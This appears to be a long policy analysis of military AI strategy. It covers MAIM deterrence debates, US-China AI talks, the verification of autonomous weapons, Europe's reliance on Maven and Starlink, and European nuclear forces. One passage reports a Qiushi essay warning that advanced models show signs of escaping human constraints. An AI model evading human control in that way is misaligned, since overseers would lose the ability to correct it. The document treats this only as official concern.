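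A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project has to know when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI might improve itself too fast for rivals to respond, and that even developers can't predict what their next model will do. Foreign spies would know less. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most forecasts give months or years of warning and that AI companies' security is lax. They are probably right that rivals could find the data centres, which are huge and give off a lot of heat. It is much harder to judge from outside how close a project is to superintelligence, and a mistake could lead one country to bomb another over an ordinary model.

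Hendrycks and Khoja would set the red line at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors. But AI already does part of that work, and its share can grow a little with each model. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which no single step seems to justify a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while the move from mostly to fully automated research might go unnoticed.

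Peter Wildeford and Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who might carry it out. That is true of the decision to start a project, but less true after an attack, when a government under pressure may blame the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it can't compete in any other way, so Washington could retaliate against Beijing for a Russian attack.

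Sabotage might also fail to stop a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the two sides kept sabotaging each other and both projects continued, but more slowly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue, more fundamentally, that a country loses much the same thing whether it stops its project or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even failed deterrence would slow the project, force the country behind it to spend on protection and reveal that country's intentions.

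If companies protected their computers well enough to defeat hackers, missiles would be the main threat left. Few governments would fire missiles at a nuclear power over a computer program, so the threat would not be credible enough to deter. Some American researchers are already working on the opposite problem, how to deter attacks on American AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that naming data centres as strategic assets could advertise both their value and their weakness. MAIM depends on those data centres staying vulnerable, but a country that also worries about theft has a strong reason to protect them.

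In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Five months later the United States and Israel were in a full-scale war with Iran, which, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Their best argument is that an uncontrolled race would bring the same dangers without any agreed limits, and critics have not really answered it. Other researchers would reduce the fear instead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to survive a rival's breakthrough, which would weaken the motive for both racing and sabotage. But the plan also includes new capabilities to counter a rival's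 AI-enabled forces, and Beijing would have to decide whether those were purely defensive.

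## What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no treaty that limits AI-enabled weapons. They have the following, none of it legally binding: a sentence about nuclear weapons that both governments published in 2024, a dialogue attached to their trade talks, a plan for an incident channel, and one American official's account of what the two presidents agreed in November 2026.

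### Human control of nuclear weapons

Official talks on AI began in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's foreign ministry published much the same sentence. The two leaders also said countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

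The statement appeared in two separate summaries of the meeting, not in a signed agreement, and neither government agreed to inspections. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the US rule also covers actions that inform the decision. As far as outsiders can tell, neither country had to change anything. The statement still gives each government a basis for objecting if the other starts to automate launches.

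In a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao suggests how to build on it. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and proposes agreeing, step by step through nuclear systems, where AI would be unacceptable. That is sensible, since much of the danger comes from using AI for warnings and advice. But each side would have to describe its warning system to the other, and China keeps even its launch procedure secret. Sun also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle. Britain and France made a similar commitment alongside the United States in 2022, so Russia is the important one still to do so.

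### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Geneva talks had no second round under Biden. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and in September China's commerce ministry said the first session had taken place during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced the results separately. The White House said they had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*,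 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI".

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" first and the AI dialogue seventh. "Strategic stability" clearly has its broad Chinese meaning here, since the list includes tariffs, drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo but no limits on weapons.

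The channel had been promised but not yet set up. In mid-November, public statements did not say who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. That seems better suited to a rogue chatbot or a cyberattack than to an uncrewed boat that has opened fire. According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That item does not mention AI, but it may matter more for AI weapons.

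Attaching the dialogue to trade talks gives it regular meetings and senior attention, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

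Requiring a person to take part in every military decision would stop a warship's guns from firing on their own at an incoming missile, which American policy allows them to do. If a person only had to take part in launching a major operation, a president could order one and then let drones choose every target.

The Chinese account is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Voice of America reported in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military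 AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a text the two governments can't check whether they meant the same thing.

Chinese officials seem worried about losing control of AI. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026). The essay does not set policy, and a government that fears runaway AI may not want fewer drones.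 But the essay is a better sign of official concern than a diplomatic phrase about human control, because Qiushi is written largely for the party's own members.

Euronews reported in 2026 that Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

### Votes, summits and China's definition

In wider forums, both countries have become harder to bring into an agreement.

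| Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Summit on responsible military AI, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed the text | Endorsed the text |
| Second summit, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Third summit, A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

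None of these texts is binding. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed. In 2023, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI, which calls for safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not.

The main treaty talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of experts had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block the start of negotiations. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough and has preferred voluntary measures.

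China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition is so narrow that the ban would cost it little. In a 2018 position paper, China listed five characteristics of such weapons:

- They carry enough payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
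- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn on their own and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

Suppose a navy sends out a boat that searches an area, selects landing craft and fires on them without human approval, while an officer ashore can recall it by radio. The boat is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the Chinese one, because the officer can stop it. The Chinese definition also leaves out a drone that nobody can recall but that attacks only radars, because the drone does not attack indiscriminately. The Chinese definition covers only weapons that hardly any commander would want, and their indiscriminate attacks would already be illegal.

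A Chinese paper from 2022 separates "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than American policy in one respect, because a drone that continues its attack after jamming cuts the radio link would not qualify as acceptable. China has not said whether it reads the requirement this way, but the PLA's interest in swarms that keep fighting without a signal suggests that it does not.

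Unofficial talks have tried to close such gaps in language. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since October 2019 and published three reports on AI terms. Xiao and colleagues argue that expert exchanges of this kind can prepare the ground for official talks.

### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last treaty limits on American and Russian nuclear forces. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. It also required them to exchange data, admit inspectors and not interfere with the satellites each used to monitor the other. Much of this had already stopped, because inspections ended in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

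China never belonged to the treaty and has refused three-way talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The treaty's expiry still affects China, because the United States is now free to deploy more warheads and the world has lost its main working example of how nuclear rivals inspect each other.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

A New START inspector could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Adding more warheads took time and heavy equipment. Inspecting a drone unit is harder because the same drone can fly with an operator choosing each target or with software choosing them all. A crew could change the setting or load a new program as soon as the inspector left.

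Engineers can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a program, and the hash changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could record the hash on one visit and compare it on the next. But the crew could load the approved version before each visit, and the hash does not show what the program does. To find that out, inspectors would have to study and test the software, which would also show them how to fool it. For example, a navy that let its rival examine its ship-recognition model would help the rival design decoys.

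The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution to these problems in 2013. Each weapon would keep a sealed record of what its operator saw and ordered before an attack. The owner would deposit a hash of the record with an international body and would have to open the record only if someone questioned the attack. The hash would reveal little before the record was opened, and would make the record difficult to forge later. The scheme would not detect a weapon that kept no record, and a country at war might refuse to open its records.

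### What each remedy would detect

Other proposals avoid inspecting the software in weapons.

| Measure | What it would detect | What each side would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on large uncrewed ships and aircraft | Extra ships and aircraft, but not their software | Numbers and bases |
| Checks on computing centres | Large training runs | Sites, chips and some information about their use |
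| Notice of exercises | Nothing directly, but unannounced activity would stand out | Dates, areas and rough size |
| Markings and conduct rules | Dangerous approaches and unmarked vehicles | Which vehicles are uncrewed |
| Incident hotline | Nothing, though it could help explain an incident | Whatever the caller chooses |

Limits on numbers could work for uncrewed fighters and large boats, which satellites can often see at their bases, but would fail for small attack drones, which fit into ordinary shipping containers. Even with a perfect count, each country could put fully autonomous software on every permitted aircraft. China has also long been reluctant to disclose its numbers, since secrecy helps protect a smaller force.

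Computing centres are easier to find than drones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes sealing a second processor in with each AI chip to report how the chip had been used. If neither bloc trusted the other's processor, each could supply one, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but, by the same formula, only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100.

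Such a system could show whether a country was training a very large model without revealing the model. That would be useful for an agreement on superintelligence, and less threatening than sabotaging a rival's data centres. It would do little about drones, whose software can run on small onboard chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that people could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, and that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. The system would also require foreign representatives inside chip factories, which neither government is likely to accept soon.

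Giving notice of exercises requires much less of the two governments. Their defence ministries agreed in 2014 to notify each other of some major military activities, and in September 2024 China gave Washington advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. The two countries could extend the practice to large swarm tests. But China often uses exercises around Taiwan to intimidate, and surprise is part of the effect. An announced exercise could also hide preparations for a real attack.

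Conduct rules look more promising, because each side could use its own radar and cameras to check compliance. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which discouraged American and Soviet ships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other. Rules for uncrewed boats could set a minimum distance, forbid head-on approaches and require a light or radio signal showing that nobody is aboard. Two boats heading towards each other at 30 knots each close one nautical mile every minute, so each extra mile of separation gives operators another minute to intervene. A signal could not prove that an operator was in control. The rules would be most useful in the days before a war, because both navies would probably ignore them once it began.

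A hotline would be too slow to stop a half-minute clash between machines, but it could help in the hours that follow. Qi argues for a very narrow one, used to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, faked or spreading, and not to settle blame. A caller would fill in a short template with the time, the affected sector, signs of possible deception, confidence about who was responsible and the steps taken to contain the problem. The template would reveal little about how a weapon works. A caller could lie, but the other side would be less likely to believe the next call if its sensors later disproved the report.

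The harder problem is getting Chinese officials to answer. They did not take American calls for hours after the 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to the American defense secretary. A narrow technical call might be easier to take, since answering it would not commit Beijing to a political position. But the PLA reserves decisions for senior leaders, and a Chinese duty officer would probably need permission before admitting that a boat had malfunctioned.

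## Where this leaves Europe

Europe buys from both the United States and China and has a war on its border. Competition between the two powers affects it in four ways. The United States is moving its attention and munitions towards Asia, European forces rely on American software and satellites, European drone makers rely on Chinese parts, and Russia is learning from China as well as from its war in Ukraine.

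In its January 2026 defence strategy, the Pentagon put the American homeland and China first and expected European allies to take the main responsibility for their own conventional defence. Since the Iran war, those allies have also had to wait for the same scarce interceptors as American forces. In *Europe*, a commentary for the think tank CEPA, Axe (2026) points out that American Patriot, THAAD and SM-3 systems provide most of the continent's missile defence. The only available substitute is the Franco-Italian SAMP/T, and its makers produce very few.

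Russia is getting foreign help with its drones. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian drone it described as autonomous, runs its AI on a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia processor. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Chinese specialists had worked on military drones at a Russian arms maker under Western sanctions. The same month, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and NATO fighter jets shot some of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones.

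### What Europe spends

EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. That is roughly $430 billion, more than SIPRI's estimate for China and a little under half of its figure for the United States. The comparison makes Europe look stronger than it is, because the money is split among 27 separate armed forces and buys less per euro than it would in China, but it also leaves out Britain, whose spending would raise the European total.

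Much of the defence funding announced in Europe is permission for governments to borrow. The European Commission's March 2025 plan was worth €800 billion, but €650 billion of that was an estimate of what governments might spend if the EU relaxed its deficit rules. The other €150 billion was SAFE, a scheme in which the EU borrows cheaply and lends to its members for arms purchases.

| Item | Amount | Stage |
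|---|---|---|
| Relaxed EU deficit rules | €650 billion | Estimate of possible extra national spending |
| SAFE loans | €150 billion | Allocated to 19 countries, which must still sign contracts with arms makers |
| European Defence Fund, 2021–2027 | About €7.3 billion | EU budget for joint research and development, awarded year by year |
| European Drone Defence Initiative | No overall budget at its launch in 2025 | Planned to be fully working by the end of 2027 |
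| French military AI, 2024–2030 | About €2 billion | Planned |
| British "digital targeting web" | £1 billion | Pledged in June 2025 |
| German attack drones from Helsing and Stark | About €540 million | First orders, which parliament's budget committee cleared in February 2026 |

Nobody publishes a total for European military AI spending. France's plan comes to about €300 million a year, while the Pentagon's 2027 request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network alone was about seven times that. France's plan exceeds the $268 million a year in Chinese contracts with known prices, but those are a fraction of what the PLA buys. The European Defence Fund has about €1 billion a year for everything from ships to software. The US Senate's draft includes more than three times that amount for the drone office DAWG, even after a reduction.

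Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, shows how much investment and orders can differ. It makes the HX-2 attack drone and software for fighter jets, and it raised €600 million in June 2025 at a valuation of about €12 billion. The German defence ministry then proposed agreements with Helsing and its rival Stark that could have grown to more than €4 billion. The budget committee approved the first orders but set a much lower ceiling on later ones. The lower ceiling was probably sensible, given the reports Bego cites that Ukrainian drones and AI routinely outperform Western companies' products at the front.

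### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters structure that would run a war, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NATO did not disclose the price. European governments were then arguing with the Trump administration about tariffs and Ukraine, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, calls the system the alliance's first AI-enabled command system for war. After NATO had installed it at two headquarters, Janes quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying the alliance was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

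Palantir has tried to calm fears that Washington could turn off NATO's Maven AI system. In October 2026, the company said the system has no "kill switch" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). Palantir's Louis Mosley said that neither the company nor the American government could disable it, according to *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (Fox and Lion, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

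That may well be true of software running on NATO's own computers, but Maven still needs security fixes, new AI models and engineers who understand it. If Washington stopped Palantir from supplying them, the installed version would probably work at first but become steadily less useful and easier to hack. European ministries could call that influence a security risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's influence.

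If support stopped, NATO's headquarters could keep using the installed version while moving work back to older programs and more staff. France and Germany have opted out of Maven, and France has built a system called Arcadia, according to Fox and Lion. But European officials told Reuters that no European product fully matches Palantir's scale, deployment and experience (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). French suppliers such as ChapsVision and Thales remain fragmented, according to ipress.ua's Ukrainian summary of a Politico article (*Європа надто залежить від Palantir. Власної цифрової альтернативи вона поки не має*).

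Replacing Maven with a European system would probably take at least three years, including the time to develop it and to persuade 32 governments to accept it. NATO took about six months to get from a list of requirements to a contract for Maven, and another 15 to reach full operating capability in June 2026, even though Maven was already a working product.

### The Starlink limits of October 2026

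On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian soldiers found that satellite terminals on their fast drones had stopped working. The terminals used Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and its military version, Starshield. Someone had imposed a speed limit of about 160 km/h, and drones that flew faster lost the connection to their operators.

The limit affected interceptor drones most. A Shahed flies at about 185 km/h, so an interceptor fast enough to catch one was too fast to stay connected. Ukrainian forces also cancelled operations, according to Радіо Свобода's *ЗСУ скасовують операції через обмеження Starlink*. President Volodymyr Zelensky warned of heavy loss of life, but there is no public count of how many Russian drones got through because of the limit. Ukraine's defence ministry prematurely announced the next day that service was back. The disruption lasted about a week,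 and Kyiv reported a stable connection on 24 October, according to Euronews' *Ukraine restores 'stable' connection to Musk's Starlink, Kyiv says* (2026).

SpaceX deliberately restricted Starlink, but who ordered the restriction on Starshield is still disputed. Musk first said that the American military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on Starshield. The White House anonymously denied any role, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). Musk later admitted that SpaceX had slowed Starlink, but still maintained that the government controlled Starshield. He accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of service by using Starlink for attacks, which Ukraine denied. President Trump denied ordering anything, while Vice President JD Vance hinted at coordination with Musk, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate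 Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026).

Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reported that the inspector general declined, calling it a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force. For a European general, not knowing who was responsible is nearly as bad as proof that someone ordered the cutoff, because an ally can negotiate with a government that has cut it off, but it is hard to negotiate when the government and the company each blame the other.

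Europe could replace only part of the service quickly. Starlink has about 11,000 satellites, while the French company Eutelsat has fewer than 700 and plans for 1,300 by 2030. Eutelsat's satellites fly about twice as high as Starlink's, so each covers more of the Earth, and several hundred are enough to cover the globe. Axe's claim that continuous worldwide coverage takes thousands of satellites is therefore too pessimistic. But Europe is short of capacity and of terminals small and cheap enough to put on an expendable drone.

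Satellites for the EU's network, IRIS², are due to start launching in 2029. Ukraine should get access in 2027 to GOVSATCOM, which pools European governments' existing satellite capacity. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, rates GOVSATCOM below IRIS² (Vivdych, 2026, *EU defense commissioner*). Germany is planning its own military network, though Kubilius had urged countries in September not to scatter their efforts (Абрамович, *ЄС будує альтернативу Starlink*). A realistic estimate is therefore partial cover within months and something comparable to today's Starlink in the 2030s.

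Armies can also respond by building drones that rely less on the connection. An interceptor that finds its own target after launch would have been much less affected by the speed limit. Dependence on an unreliable supplier is therefore another reason to want autonomy, alongside jamming and the shortage of pilots.

### Chinese parts in European drones

China's control over drone parts is less visible because it works through export licences. China has restricted exports of some drone components since 2023. The EU also gets nearly all its rare-earth magnets from China, and when China tightened licensing for rare earths in April 2025, several European car-parts makers had to stop production lines within weeks.

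In October 2024, China sanctioned the American drone company Skydio for selling drones to Taiwan's fire service, cutting it off from its only battery supplier. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect to find another supplier until the following spring. One company therefore expected to need about six months to replace one part, even though it could still buy from the rest of the world market.

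A cut-off for the whole of Europe would be harder to cope with, since everyone would be looking for the same substitutes. But drones need little material. If the magnets in a small drone's four motors weigh 25 grams in total, two million drones, about what Ukraine made in 2024, would need 50 tonnes of magnets. A magnet factory that opened in Narva, Estonia, in 2025 can make about 2,000 tonnes a year. If each drone carries a 150 watt-hour battery, two million need 0.3 gigawatt-hours of cells, a tiny fraction of what Korean-owned factories in Poland and Hungary can produce.

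Those factories make car parts and would have to change their products, and some of their raw materials come from China. There is some encouraging evidence from Ukraine, where the company Vyriy delivered 1,000 attack drones with locally made components in 2025, though some of the materials inside were still Chinese. If Europe places orders in advance, it could probably supply its armies with basic drones within a year or two of a cut-off. Otherwise, it would have to compete with its own car industry during a crisis.

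### What Europe could choose

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, thinks European officials are reckless to turn away from American technology, according to Oren (2026), in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*. Karp has a commercial interest in this argument, but NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, makes a similar one without that interest. Rutte told the European Parliament in January 2026 that anyone who thought Europe could defend itself without the United States should "keep on dreaming". Shared software also lets allies pass targets to each other in seconds. The argument is strong for the next few years, when Europe has no other source for much of what it needs. It is weaker as a long-term plan, because the October outage disrupted an American service that allies had helped to pay for and that a country was using to fight for its survival.

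Helsing's co-founder Torsten Reil wants Europe to "develop homegrown systems that we control", partly so that Europeans can decide how much autonomy to accept. The SAFE rules also favour European control. Parts made outside the EU, Ukraine and the EU's close partners can generally make up no more than 35% of a product's cost, and makers of AI systems and larger drones must be free to change the design without a foreign government's permission. The obvious objection is cost, since the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated in 2025 that replacing America's conventional contribution to European defence would cost about $1 trillion over 25 years. Governments also prefer to buy from their own countries' companies, and a dispute between the French and German partners stalled Europe's main joint fighter project for much of 2025.

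Europe could spend less by specialising in a few things that others need, such as Finnish radar satellites, interceptor drones made with Ukraine, or the machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which every maker of the most advanced chips depends on. Bego describes how smaller countries use such "chokepoints" as leverage. But the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China largely under American pressure, so much of the benefit has gone to the United States. Specialising in these products also would not protect Europe from ballistic missiles.

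Europe can combine these choices. The cases above suggest buying American interceptors until others can make enough, while paying for European communications and command software, because a supplier can change those services overnight. By contrast, a Patriot battery already in Poland would keep working during a dispute with Washington, at least until it needed parts or more missiles.

### Whether the spending surge lets Europe catch up

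Bego is more hopeful. High defence spending could give new companies in smaller countries a first customer, as Cold War contracts did in Silicon Valley. Battlefield experience could also help, as it has in Ukraine and in Israel, whose AI industry ranks seventh in the world by one measure. And if investors tire of paying for ever larger models, cheaper ones that are good enough could favour countries that are better at using AI than at inventing it.

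The investment figures are only weak evidence that Europe is catching up with the United States. American defence-technology investment is still about three times that of all European NATO members combined. Venture investment in the EU's dual-use AI companies, which make products for civilian and military use, grew by about 80% between 2024 and 2025. But venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe together raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the 2024 total. These two growth figures cover different companies and come from different sources. If they were comparable, they would imply that American investment grew faster than Europe's and that the gap widened.

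Even if European investment grew much faster than American investment, it would take years to catch up. If American investment starts at three times Europe's and grows by 50% a year while Europe's grows by 80%, Europe needs six years to draw level. European start-ups also have to sell to more than two dozen defence ministries, whereas Silicon Valley developed with one very large customer, and Israel and South Korea each have one army and a permanent threat nearby.

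Bego calls the conclusions speculative and does not assess how well the weapons work in battle, which is what a defence ministry most needs to know. Catching up in the market would not necessarily end dependence. Ukraine is the best example of a middle power that has used war to become a leader in drones, but a speed limit on an American satellite service still grounded some of its interceptors. Bego's argument is more convincing for drones and software, where small companies can compete, than for satellites, chips and missile defences, which take a decade and tens of billions of euros to develop.

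### The AI Act and autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is Europe's best-known contribution to AI policy. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments did not want the EU to decide what their armies could use. According to the act's preamble, the law of war is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

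The exemption depends on how a system is used. Ship-recognition software that a company sells only to a navy is exempt, but the act applies if a border agency uses the same program to find migrants' boats. A general-purpose model on the open market must also meet the act's requirements, even if an army is among its customers.

In 2018 the European Parliament voted 566 to 47 for a resolution urging governments to work for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. It repeated the call in 2021 in a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 364 votes to 274. Neither resolution is binding. EU law does, however, bar the European Defence Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without meaningful human control. That rule covers about €1 billion a year and does not restrict how national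 governments spend their own money.

Supporters of European leadership on rules hope that other countries will copy Europe's rules, as many copied the EU's data-protection law. Foreign companies followed that law because they wanted European customers. The PLA and the Pentagon don't depend on European customers, and neither Washington nor Beijing signed the text at the A Coruña summit. European rules could still influence what European companies export and what allies demand when they fight beside American forces. But countries bordering Russia are unlikely to accept limits that Russia ignores.

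### Two small nuclear arsenals

The American promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons has always required some faith. In 1961, Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would trade New York for Paris. Trump's threats in January 2026 to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally, made that doubt much more pressing. If European leaders stop believing the promise, they can fall back on France's arsenal of about 290 warheads and Britain's of about 225. Russia has more than 4,000 in its stockpile.

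Britain and France have changed their nuclear policies. In July 2025 they declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. Britain also decided to buy 12 F-35A jets that can carry American nuclear bombs. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has. He offered to involve allies in nuclear exercises and to send French nuclear-capable aircraft to their bases temporarily, though only a French president could order the use of French nuclear weapons.

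The British purchase makes Britain more dependent on the United States, because Washington controls the bombs. Britain can fire its submarine missiles without American permission, but it draws them from a shared stock in the US state of Georgia and relies on American maintenance. If that support ended, the missiles already aboard would remain usable for some time, perhaps years. A British replacement would probably take more than a decade, whereas France already makes its own missiles.

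Better submarine tracking would threaten Britain more than France. Each country has four missile submarines and normally keeps at least one at sea, but Britain has no other nuclear weapons of its own. If Russia had a 10% chance of finding and following any one submarine, Britain with one boat at sea would face a 10% chance that its only hidden weapons were exposed. If France also had one boat at sea and the chances were independent, the risk that Russia had found both would be 1%. This is a good argument for coordinating patrols, but it would be much weaker if Russia gained a new kind of sensor that worked equally well against both boats.

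As with American submarines, the most likely danger is near home, where a Russian submarine or underwater drone could detect a British or French submarine as it leaves its base in Scotland or Brittany. Adding French warheads would not help if they went to sea on the same submarine, but spreading aircraft among allied bases would, as would sending out more submarines in a crisis. France reportedly had three at sea in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Moscow could misread such a move, just as Washington could misread China sending out its launchers.
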